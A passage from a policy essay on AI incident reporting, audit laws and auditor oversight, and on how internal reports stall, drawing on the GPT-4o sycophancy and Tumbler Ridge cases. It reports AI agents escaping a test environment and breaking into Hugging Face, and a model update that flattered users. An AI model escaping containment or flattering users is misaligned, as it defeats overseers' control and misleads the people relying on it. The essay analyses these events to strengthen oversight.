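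NASA's system would suit deployers better than developers. Thousands of hospitals, employers and public offices use AI, so a report from one of them could stay anonymous. A nurse could report that a tool suggested a wrong dose and a colleague caught it in time. The body receiving such reports should have no power to punish hospitals and no need to please developers. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, looks like a poor candidate while its staff report informally to the White House.

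For the few leading developers, compulsory reports and a separate investigator make more sense. The small number of companies helps here, because an investigator could get to know each one well. If a thorough investigation took five people four months, ten investigations a year would need about 17 full-time staff. Commercial secrecy would be an obstacle, but aircraft makers also have designs to protect, and the NTSB still gets to see them.

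The investigator would need a right to the evidence. Officials can usually collect the wreckage and flight recorders after a plane crash, but most of the evidence of a break-out is in the developer's logs, which the company could delete under its ordinary retention rules before anyone asked for them. A law would have to make the company preserve its logs and the exact version of the model from the moment it discovered an incident.

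None of the five reporting duties sets up such an investigator. Under Article 73, the developer will investigate its own incident, but must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the findings. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike and worked with two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, on an assessment of the models' behaviour. The non-profits published their own report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's and about five weeks after the first disclosure. That was quick and unusually open, but OpenAI chose its investigators, could have chosen none, and does not have to respond to their recommendations in writing.

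### What California does with a report

Incident reports help only if the agency that receives them can tell which are urgent. In California, that agency is the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which also deals with wildfires and earthquakes. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put SB 53 into practice, treats the sorting of incident reports as one of the early choices that will shape the state's approach for years. It also recommends that California make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the study's writers has since joined Cal OES, so the agency has at least some of this expertise.

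Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can submit reports confidentially. The page gives no criteria for ranking reports and no count of those received. Sidhu and colleagues point out that AI has no standard scale for classifying incidents, so the agency can't adopt an existing one.

Cal OES could rank reports by whether the danger is continuing, whether other developers might have the same weakness, and whether evidence will disappear if it waits. By those tests, OpenAI's June alert would have been urgent, because the agents were still running and other companies were running similar evaluations. Ranking reports by the harm already done would have put it near the bottom. A report of one completed, well-understood failure that had injured someone might need a careful investigation but not a phone call that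 night. Reports from the public will need a separate queue and someone to check it for the rare incident that a developer should have reported.

According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, Cal OES may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after strongly considering trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law. Other developers are not on the list, so if one company reported a way to escape a test environment, and its rivals used the same environment, the law would not clearly let Cal OES send them the report. United's warning similarly stayed within the company.

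From January 2027, Cal OES must also publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. If the first summary lists no incidents for a year in which the governor's office counted dozens of break-outs, the most likely explanation will be that the law's definition of a critical safety incident excludes them.

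## Laws and agreements that require audits and register auditors

A yearly audit brings in an outsider even when the company hasn't recognised a problem it should report. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have required such audits of the largest AI developers from January 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. Illinois passed the first American law of this kind in July 2026. In September, California enacted two laws about auditors, and six companies promised the White House that they would hire auditors. The EU has two audit schemes, one for AI models and one for large online platforms.

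| Arrangement | Who sets the criteria | Who picks and pays the auditor | What the auditor may see | Who reads the report | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | The law lists topics; the developer writes its own safety framework | Developer | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | The state and the public, both with redactions | Attorney General, with fines up to $1 million, then $3 million |
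| California AB 1405 (registry by 2029) | Whichever state law requires the audit | Left to that law; the auditee may pay | Left to that law | Auditee | The state can strike off the auditor |
| California SB 813 (criteria by 2028) | The state, for the verifiers; they propose their own tests of AI systems | Auditee, if it wants an assessment | Whatever the two agree | Auditee; the state gets a yearly report on methods | The state can end a verifier's designation |
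| White House accord (auditors by 31 December 2026) | Each company | Each company | Left to company and auditor | Left to the company, whose board committee reviews compliance | Nobody |
| EU code of practice for AI models | Developer, within the code's rules | Developer | The model with and without its safeguards | The Commission's AI Office; the public gets a summary at most | The Commission, under the AI Act |
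| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | The Act and the Commission's audit rules | Platform | All relevant data and premises | Regulators in full; the public with redactions | The Commission, with fines up to 6% of yearly turnover |

All six let the company choose its auditor, although the Gujarat experiment suggests this choice matters a great deal.

### Illinois and the yearly audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law requires audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that this requirement goes further than the California and New York laws. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as a move from self-reporting to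 verification.

The auditor mostly checks whether the developer has kept its own promises. The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires each large developer to publish a framework covering ten topics, such as the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models inside the company. The Act doesn't set the thresholds. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with its framework and with the Act's rules on publishing information.

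A developer that expects to be audited against its own framework has a reason to promise less. One developer might promise to withhold any model that gives useful help with a biological weapon in more than 1% of trials, while another sets its limit at 20%. If both release models that help in 10% of trials, the first has broken its framework and the second has not, so the developer that made the more cautious promise gets the worse audit result. Publicity partly offsets this incentive, because outsiders can compare the frameworks and a company that makes a material change has to publish its justification within 30 days.

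To limit conflicts of interest, the Act bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and from making payment depend on the audit's result. The report must list the people who worked on the audit and any conflicts they have. But the Act does not define "financial interest". Owning shares in the developer would clearly disqualify an auditor, but earning $20 million from consulting for the developer, on top of $1 million for the audit, might not. The Act also does not limit how many years an auditor can serve the same developer, require a waiting period before an auditor's employee joins the developer, or stop a developer from replacing an auditor who wrote a critical report.

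The Act entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. It doesn't mention interviews or tests of the models. An auditor could argue that it needs both, but the Act provides nobody to appeal to if the developer refuses. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions protect trade secrets but could leave the auditor without the working papers that others would need to check the audit later.

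The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe what it removed and why as far as those concerns allow. The state also receives the redacted copy, and the Act lets the developer withhold the protected passages even if officials ask for them. Another clause exempts any unredacted report in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps through a lawsuit. Until they do, the officials who decide whether to punish a developer see only the published version of the audit.

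Only the Attorney General can seek a fine when a developer skips the audit or breaks its own framework, and an honest audit report may supply the evidence for a case. The fines are small, at one million dollars for a first violation, which is about what Brundage and colleagues estimate a single audit would cost at their second level of assurance. A company that skipped its first audit might therefore lose no more than it saved, though it would also have to explain itself in public, which may worry it more. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who does the work badly.

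From 2027, Illinois will require large developers to file a yearly statement with the state's emergency management agency and pay a share of the cost of administering the Act. The agency can itself penalise companies that do not. Illinois has not applied this levy to audits, but a similar one could pay for auditors the state chooses.

### California and the registration of auditors

California will regulate auditors, whom Illinois leaves almost unregulated. However, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California has no equivalent to Illinois's audit requirement.

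California's AB 1405 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" audit without registering. The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines a covered audit as one that checks the internal controls, processes or systems an AI system needs to comply with state law. An audit done under Illinois law would probably not count, since auditors have to list the California laws they work under. The registry could cover few audits of frontier AI when it opens unless California first passes a law requiring them.

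To register, an auditor has to describe its services, list its accreditations, and explain which standards it uses and why people should believe its methods work. The state does not test any of this, and it has to publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement. But the law also requires auditors to print their registration number on every advertisement, and they may benefit from looking official.

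AB 1405 is stricter than Illinois law about auditor independence. An auditor may not judge its own earlier work, such as a monitoring system it built for the client. It also may not assign anyone to an audit who had material responsibility for the subject of that audit at the client company in the past 12 months. Its staff may not discuss employment with the client during an audit. Earlier drafts also barred an auditor from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit, but the final law lets the auditor start the next day. Payment at a reasonable rate does not count as a conflict of interest.

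If licensed accountants follow their profession's own rules, the law treats them as meeting its independence standards. It also accepts their reports as meeting its reporting standards, provided they cover the required subjects. When the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it refers the case to the state's accountancy board. This avoids making accounting firms follow two sets of rules, but accountancy rules offer little guidance on how to tell whether a model is deliberately failing a test.

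Every registered auditor must tell the client what it could not examine, including gaps in its access, and keep the evidence for ten years. Because the report goes only to the client, an outsider who suspects a lenient audit would have trouble proving it, and a client who received one has no reason to complain. The auditor's own employees are therefore the most likely source of useful complaints, and the law forbids the auditor from silencing or punishing them. After a complaint, the agency may investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General, but the auditor first gets a chance to correct the problem or contest the removal.

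The registry may also be expensive for small evaluators. The agency estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The law lets the agency charge fees to recover its reasonable costs. If 50 auditors split that cost equally, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford this, but many non-profits could not. The agency could base fees on each auditor's income, or the legislature could cover part of the cost.

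### Verification without an obligation

SB 813 creates a more selective status, "independent verification organisation". By 1 January 2028, the same agency must publish criteria for designating these bodies and procedures for suspending them. Applicants must show that they have technical experts, that they can manage conflicts of interest, and that their operations and management are independent of the companies they assess. They also propose the tests and measures they will use, which the agency can consider when deciding whether to designate them.

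The law does not require anyone to hire one of these organisations. Earlier versions gave developers a strong reason to do so, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Suppose a certified medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and the injured patient sues. Under one early draft, the developer could have used the certificate as a defence. A later draft would have required the court to presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the patient proved otherwise. Under the final law, the fact that an audit took place is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

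California was right to drop the liability shield while nobody knows how good these assessments will be. A shield would make a certificate so valuable that developers would look for the most lenient assessor, and people injured by badly assessed systems would bear the losses. Supporters of a shield could reasonably argue that a voluntary scheme needs a reward, because a developer that submits to a demanding assessment takes on costs that its rivals avoid. Without the shield, demand for assessments will have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from insurers or from customers who refuse to buy an unverified system.

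OpenAI and Anthropic supported California's approach. Their support is some evidence that large developers can accept outside verification, but it committed them to little, since neither law requires them to buy an audit. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, objected. It has argued more generally that governments should not mandate outside audits of AI before mature standards exist. AB 1405 partly addresses this concern by requiring auditors to follow recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". But standards rarely mature before anyone uses them, and the delay until 2028 and 2029 gives the agency time to consult. SB 813 requires working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

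The idea of verification organisations has spread beyond California. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a non-profit that promotes them, as the source of the bill. Virginia has so far chosen to study the subject, under HB 797. The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, contains provisions on independent verification. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

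Illinois's SB 315 lets a developer comply by following federal rules instead, but only if those rules require audits and incident reports at least roughly as strict as the state's.

### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed on 29 September 2026 has four layers: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. It is voluntary but "morally binding", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes part of the accord as "police yourselves".

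The accord had no dates until December, when the companies met a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The White House published the resulting commitments on one of its social media accounts. As Stan sets them out, each company will do the following:

- By 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls.
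- By 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The auditors will therefore arrive up to a month before the standards they might use. A company could use that time to ask its auditor whether a draft standard is precise enough to test. The risk is that an auditor who helps write the standards will later be judging its own work. AB 1405 would forbid that in a covered audit if the auditor's contribution was material, but the accord has no binding rule against it.

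A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. When its board committee meets in January, the auditor may have had only a few weeks to work and may have nothing to report. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that President Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. That board could press the companies for finished audits, but to do much more it would need some power over them.

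*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about meeting an earlier set of promises, made in 2023. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was only a little over half, and the average for protecting model weights was 17%. A company that kept its promises without telling anyone would have scored badly, so the figures measure disclosure better than conduct. They are still a reason to ask the six companies to publish their auditors' names, terms and findings, because otherwise outsiders won't know whether the companies have kept this promise.

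### What European law adds

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks developers to have independent outside evaluators test their most capable models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. Developers can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators and could not find any. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is realistic in a field with a few hundred specialists, but it lets developers benefit from a shortage they could help end by paying for more evaluators.

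The code also covers models after release. Developers have to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the models' chains of thought where these exist. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test responsibly and publish their findings. This is better access than most outside researchers have had, but the developer selects the evaluators, and people can disagree about how many are "adequate".

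Signing the code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, according to thezvi in *The Week in AI Governance*. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the AI Act's underlying duties and show the Commission how it does so. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, which none of the American arrangements provides for. An evaluator that is lenient with its client therefore runs some risk that the regulator will repeat the work.

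Article 37 of the Digital Services Act is the closest existing parallel to the Illinois law, a comparison Cooley also makes. Each very large platform or search engine must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit firm cannot have sold related services to the platform in the previous 12 months, cannot sell them for 12 months afterwards, and cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The platform must give the auditor access to its data and premises. If the audit opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to carry out the auditor's recommendations or explain in writing why it will not. Regulators receive the full report.

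The first reports came out in late November 2024 and showed three difficulties that an Illinois auditor is likely to meet. First, many of the Act's duties use vague words such as "effective" or "timely", so auditors often tested platforms against definitions the platforms had supplied. Second, some auditors gave no opinion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. This was a cautious choice for a firm worried about contradicting a regulator, but it left readers without an opinion on the most disputed questions. Third, one negative finding makes the overall verdict negative under the Commission's rules, so a platform that failed a single minor duty gets the same verdict as one that failed twenty.

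It is hard to tell how much effect these audits have had. Their reports have not yet clearly led to a penalty. The Commission fined X in December 2025, but it had opened that investigation two years earlier, before any audit report existed. The reports may have led platforms to make improvements that went unnoticed.

### Who should inspect the auditors

All these arrangements depend on someone noticing when an auditor does poor work. Brundage and colleagues want a dedicated body to do this. The usual model for such a body is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, weeks after a jury convicted Arthur Andersen.

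An accounting firm has to register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) before it can audit a company listed in the United States. The board writes auditing standards, inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years, and can fine or expel them. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through a levy, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. Its inspectors pick some of a firm's audits and read the working papers to check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion, without repeating the whole audit.

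In 2023 the board's inspectors found that 46% of the audits they reviewed lacked sufficient evidence. The figure overstates how common the problem is because inspectors concentrate on risky audits, and weak evidence doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. But two decades after Enron, many auditors still gather too little evidence, and only an inspector with access to their files would see that.

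Even occasional inspections could give an auditor a reason to be strict. In the earlier made-up example, the auditor did better by being lenient when the chance of exposure was 5%, but would do better by being strict if it rose above 12%. Suppose an inspector reviews one audit in eight and recognises a lenient one 60% of the time. This adds a 7.5% chance of being caught and brings the total to just over 12%. Inspecting one in ten would bring it to slightly under 11%, which is not enough unless the penalty also rises.

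An AI version of the board would need a register of auditors, files to inspect and standards to judge them by. California will have the register and will require evidence to be kept for ten years, but its agency investigates complaints instead of inspecting routinely. Illinois lets developers stop auditors from keeping papers. A developer could store the papers securely on its own premises for the inspector to read there, as long as the auditor had sealed a copy that the developer could not alter.

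Audit standards are harder to establish. The PCAOB began by adopting standards that accountants had already written over decades, but AI has no comparable set. Without one, an inspector can check whether an auditor ran the tests it described, but will struggle to show that they were the wrong tests.

An oversight board can be compromised too. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect from board employees, some of whom later joined the firm. KPMG used the lists to improve its files before the inspectors arrived. In 2019, the SEC fined KPMG $50 million for this and for cheating on internal training exams. AI has so few specialists that inspectors and auditors would probably know one another even better than they do in accounting.

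Private accreditation is quicker to set up. An accreditation body checks that an evaluator has competent staff and sound procedures, often against an international standard, and the evaluator pays for the check. The British proposal to have the UK Accreditation Service certify AI evaluators follows this model. It suits routine work such as bias tests of hiring tools, where many firms use the same method. But where several accreditation bodies compete, an evaluator can choose the most lenient one, just as an auditee can choose a lenient auditor. Each EU country avoids this by having a single national accreditation body.

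Accreditation also tends to examine procedures more closely than results. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had the required official status and followed a recognised procedure when it approved the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants. It visited PIP's premises eight times between 1998 and 2008, but it announced every visit in advance and never had the implants tested. It missed that PIP was filling implants with industrial silicone, a fraud French health inspectors discovered in 2010. An AI auditor who reads a developer's safety policies without testing the model could make the same mistake.

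The remaining option is for the state to do the audits itself or appoint the auditors. This removes the client's influence and lets officials read everything. American bank regulators already work this way. Their examiners spend much of the year inside the largest banks, and some of the regulators are funded by fees from the banks they supervise. But direct examination doesn't guarantee that problems get fixed. Examiners had found many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses but failed to get them corrected before it collapsed in March 2023 with 31 supervisory findings unresolved. An AI agency would also need protection from the kind of political pressure that has reached CAISI.

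The choice between these options should depend on the number of audits. If six frontier developers each have one audit a year, and two inspectors need six weeks to review each file, the reviews require less than two full-time staff. A separate board would then be excessive, and a state could appoint every auditor itself and pay them from a levy like the one in Illinois. With 5,000 audits of hiring tools a year, appointing each auditor individually would be slow. Accreditation could be used to check auditors before they start, and if a routine file took two days to review, about six inspectors could review one in eight files.

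Inspecting auditors therefore costs little compared with the audits, and is worth doing under any of the three systems. Inspection is a weaker safeguard than selecting auditors independently, because an inspector reads only what the auditor chose to record. If an auditor never asked for the logs of a dangerous test, the file may look complete without them.

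## What happens to a report inside the company that receives it

For a report to get a fault fixed, people at the company have to receive it, judge whether it is serious, pass it to someone with authority, decide what to do, make the repair and check that it worked. A failure at any of these steps can leave the fault in place.

### How small losses add up

Suppose a company gets 1,000 reports in a year, all describing real faults worth fixing. The shares in the table are made up.

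| Step | What has to happen | Share that pass | Reports left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt | The report reaches a team that handles such faults | 90% | 900 |
| Triage | Somebody recognises the fault as real and serious | 70% | 630 |
| Escalation | The report reaches a person with authority to act | 60% | 378 |
| Decision | That person chooses to fix the fault | 60% | 227 |
| Repair | Engineers make the change | 70% | 159 |
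| Check | Somebody tests whether the change worked | – | 159, minus failed repairs |

Most reports that reach a step get past it, but only about 16% of all reports lead to a repair (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 0.16), or about 159 of 1,000 reports. If the company improved its reporting form until every report reached the right team, it would repair about 176 faults. If it instead approved 90% of the repairs that reached a decision-maker, up from 60%, it would repair about 238.

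Without the final check, the company may close reports on faults that still exist. Suppose a jailbreak works in 6% of attempts. If it fails 20 times in a row after the repair, the tester has learned little, because an unrepaired model would pass the same test 29% of the time. It takes 49 failed attempts to bring that chance down to 5%. The tester should also reword the attack, since a new filter may block only the exact text in the report.

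### How many reports lead to a fix

*SoK* (2026), a review of how well AI systems find security holes, compared programmes that report software flaws to the owners of the code. The table gives counts for some of these programmes.

| How the report arrives | Programme | Reports | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the owner's normal workflow | OSS-Fuzz, an automated testing service | 23,907 | 71% within 90 days |
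| As one of a selected few | Project Zero, a Google security team | 376 | 93% |
| As one of a selected few | Big Sleep, Google's AI bug finder | 87 | 94% |
| In bulk, after review by another firm | Anthropic | 1,871 | 25% |
| In bulk, sent directly | Anthropic | 3,216 | 5% |

The route does not explain the whole gap, because the programmes' reports also differ in severity, validity and age. Owners may still be working through Anthropic's reports. The reports also concern ordinary software flaws, which are usually easier to define and repair than a chatbot's bad advice.

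Companies also fail to act on advice from outside auditors. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms had made recommendations that nobody carried out. One such recommendation is enough to put an auditor in this group, so the figure doesn't measure the share of recommendations that fail.

Some reports get no further than the first step. Piao and colleagues describe how researchers warned several companies that one hidden character could disrupt their commercial language models. The researchers got little response, and most of the companies did not fix the flaw at the time.

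A good process can fail when reports arrive faster than staff can assess them. If a team can assess 100 reports a week and 120 arrive, the backlog passes 500 within six months, and a new report waits more than five weeks before anyone opens it. Staff may then skim reports or reject whole classes of them. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of open-source bug reports, found that maintainers followed up less on bugs that AI had discovered. It also notes that Google paused part of its open-source bounty programme in October 2026, amid a surge of AI spam.

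A team with enough staff can benefit from the same tools. According to *SoK*, Google's Chrome team took a median of 16 to 26 days to fix flaws whose reports credited an AI system. For outside reports in general, the median in 2026 was 36 to 45 days.

### What staff have told researchers

Most of what researchers know about the later steps comes from interviews. In late 2019, Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). All worked on "responsible AI", which includes making systems fair, safe and accountable. Eleven volunteered for this work outside their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. Their employers mostly acted only after bad publicity or pressure from regulators.

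Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Coworkers were usually friendly, but the ethics staff had little authority. The main obstacles they described were pressure to launch products, targets that left out ethics, and constant reorganisations.

More recent research shows some progress. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. Companies had created specialist jobs, and more teams kept databases of failures reported by users. But more than 120 of the studies found that companies often gave responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development.

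These interviews are good evidence of how a report can stall but weaker evidence of how often it happens, since people who agree to talk may be unusually frustrated. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements. Staff may also not know why a manager decided against them. Only two of the 161 studies included controlled experiments, so the evidence for most of the organisational factors discussed here is testimony.

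### A named owner with the power to act

A report can go unanswered because everyone assumes a colleague is dealing with it. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) found this belief among product managers, especially at larger companies, although they have a lot of influence over how products use AI. One trusted that colleagues had "already approved" a tool as responsible. A person interviewed by Rakova and colleagues was often asked "Whose job is this?" after raising concerns about fairness. A company can avoid this by giving each report to one named person, who must either fix the fault by a set date or record the reason for leaving it.

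That person also needs the power to delay or withdraw a product. A former ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice-president would support a team that got in the way of a launch. Ethics staff had to rely on persuasion. One tried to find out who had the most influence on a product team. Another avoided the word "ethics" and offered to help make a better product. These tactics sometimes worked, but the outcome depended more on personal relationships than on how serious the fault was.

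At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues ran, several groups recommended giving people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, a veto that nobody could overrule. Such a veto could hold up a useful product over a trivial fault. Its holders might also never use it, for fear of being blamed for an expensive delay. A milder option would let the safety team pause a release for five days while a senior manager decides whether to proceed and writes down the reasons.

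People with the authority to act on a report can still make a bad decision. OpenAI's on-call staff considered the alert of 27 June 2026 and let the hacking test continue. Two weeks later, the agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Rewards and distance

Staff have less reason to act on a report if doing so hurts their own results. Ali and colleagues heard about product teams with targets for revenue or user numbers, where an employee who held up a launch could put a promotion at risk. One intern's job was to find proof that a company would lose more money by ignoring a harm than by reducing how much people used its platform. He never saw proof that was concrete enough. Preventing a harm doesn't show up in a company's accounts the way the cost of a delay does.

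Safety targets can help if they are chosen carefully. Staff rewarded for the number of faults they repair might pick the easiest ones. It would be better to reward them for escalating seemingly serious faults early, even if an honest investigation later finds a false alarm.

A safety team that works far from the product team tends to learn about problems late. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming (deliberately trying to make an AI system misbehave) or worked closely with it. Eleven described testing that started only after engineers had built the software, when a serious finding means expensive rework and a late launch. Reorganisations can also separate people who need to work together, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

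Safety and product teams can also be too close. One red teamer told Ren and colleagues that testers who know how developers trained a model let that knowledge guide their search and become less creative. Testers could avoid both problems by joining a project early but reporting to a manager outside it.

### Bad news and the board

Managers can also weaken a finding before it reaches anyone senior. A tester in the same study recalled that, on the fifth day of an exercise, the boss hinted that the testers should let the defending team win to avoid trouble later. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. The study's sample was small, and more than half of the participants had less than a year of red-teaming experience, so such pressure may be less common among established teams.

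A manager who rarely hears bad news may conclude that there is none. A director at one large company told Ali and colleagues that ethical problems "rarely surface" there. But academics had publicly criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

Staff who can report directly to the board can go around a manager who won't listen. After the two 737 MAX crashes, shareholders sued Boeing's directors for failing to oversee safety. In 2021 a Delaware judge let the case go ahead, partly because the shareholders had plausibly alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The case settled for $237.5 million, so no court ruled on whether better oversight would have prevented the crashes. The board committees promised under the White House accord will have the same weakness if they hear about safety only from the chief executive.

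### Thresholds and the slow acceptance of faults

With a written threshold, staff know in advance when they must act. This also makes it harder for a manager to see a bad result and then decide it is acceptable. But staff may give no further thought to a case that falls just short of the threshold.

A threshold also needs a fixed baseline. Suppose a company approves any update that raises its chatbot's rate of dangerous medical advice by no more than 10% relative to the previous version. Seven updates that each raise the rate by 10% would all pass, but together they would almost double it (1.1^7 ≈ 1.95).

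The best-known study of this kind of drift is about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds into its flight on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. Engineers had seen damaged O-rings after earlier flights, starting in 1981. They studied the damage, judged the risk acceptable and kept approving launches. On the night before the disaster, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching in such cold weather. NASA officials challenged them, and the company's managers then reversed the advice.

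In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to treat a warning sign as normal because nothing terrible has followed it. Vaughan found that NASA's staff had mostly followed the rules, so following them more strictly would not have saved the crew.

AI companies also release models with known faults. Before the sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI tested its models for hallucination and deception, but mostly to track progress, and poor results did not directly block a launch. Staff could therefore record the same fault launch after launch without ever having to decide how much of it was too much. This does not prove drift, since every current model has some such faults and a company that waited for a perfect one would release nothing.

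### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Before the update went out, OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. Researchers were also studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but this work had not become part of the release process. Some of the expert testers who felt that the model was slightly off were more worried about its tone and style, and their testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Decision-makers therefore had only a vague concern to consider.

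OpenAI gave more weight to trial users' approval, which was a poor test for sycophancy because people often enjoy flattery. The company had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Both the training and the trial therefore favoured agreeable answers, so the trial was unlikely to reveal the fault. OpenAI's safety tests, which could block a launch, focused mostly on harm by malicious users.

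The decision looks more obviously wrong now than it did at the time. If testers feel uneasy about many updates that turn out well, a company that waits every time will delay useful improvements. Still, the company could have asked the testers what was bothering them and designed a test for it. A few days' delay would have done little harm compared with a faulty launch on a service that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

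Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also promised tests for sycophancy, an early trial that some users could join, and clearer notes on each update's known limitations. An outsider could best judge whether OpenAI has kept the first promise from a list of launches it has since delayed because of testers' doubts.

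### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged a ChatGPT account belonging to a resident of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The alert concerned a user, not a fault in the model, and staff had to decide whether to warn anyone outside the company. They banned the account but did not tell the police. DW reports that on 10 February 2026 the account's owner, who was 18, killed two relatives at home and six people at a local school, and then took her own life.

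OpenAI has confirmed that staff considered contacting the police, according to CP24 (2026). Fortune (2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that about a dozen employees debated it. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* adds that some of them wanted to contact the police and that the company's leaders decided against it. This part is less certain, because Edelson is a law firm campaigning on the case and relies on press reports.

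O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the company had not referred a user to the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning", which its written threshold for referral required.

One reason for a strict threshold, which OpenAI has pointed out, is that frequent referrals could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced. In a made-up example, reviewers see 10,000 accounts a year that mention violence, and five of the owners will go on to attack someone. With a strict threshold, the reviewers refer 100 people to the police, including one future attacker. With a looser one, they refer 2,000, including four. The looser threshold leads them to refer three more attackers, but also 1,897 more people who would have hurt nobody. OpenAI decided how to balance these outcomes alone, though the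 public should also have a say.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referring accounts. O'Leary accepts that a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a method and a time, and writes that the company would refer the same account today. Experts in mental health and behaviour now help with difficult cases. OpenAI also promised to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police and to get better at spotting banned users who return. It had discovered the attacker's second account only after her name became public.

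The company began revising its criteria several months before the letter of 26 February, so probably before the attack. O'Leary does not mention any review of cases that staff had closed under the old criteria. Such a review might have led someone to look at the June account again, and any company that loosens its criteria should do one. Nobody knows whether a call to the police would have prevented an attack eight months later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

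### What the two cases can establish

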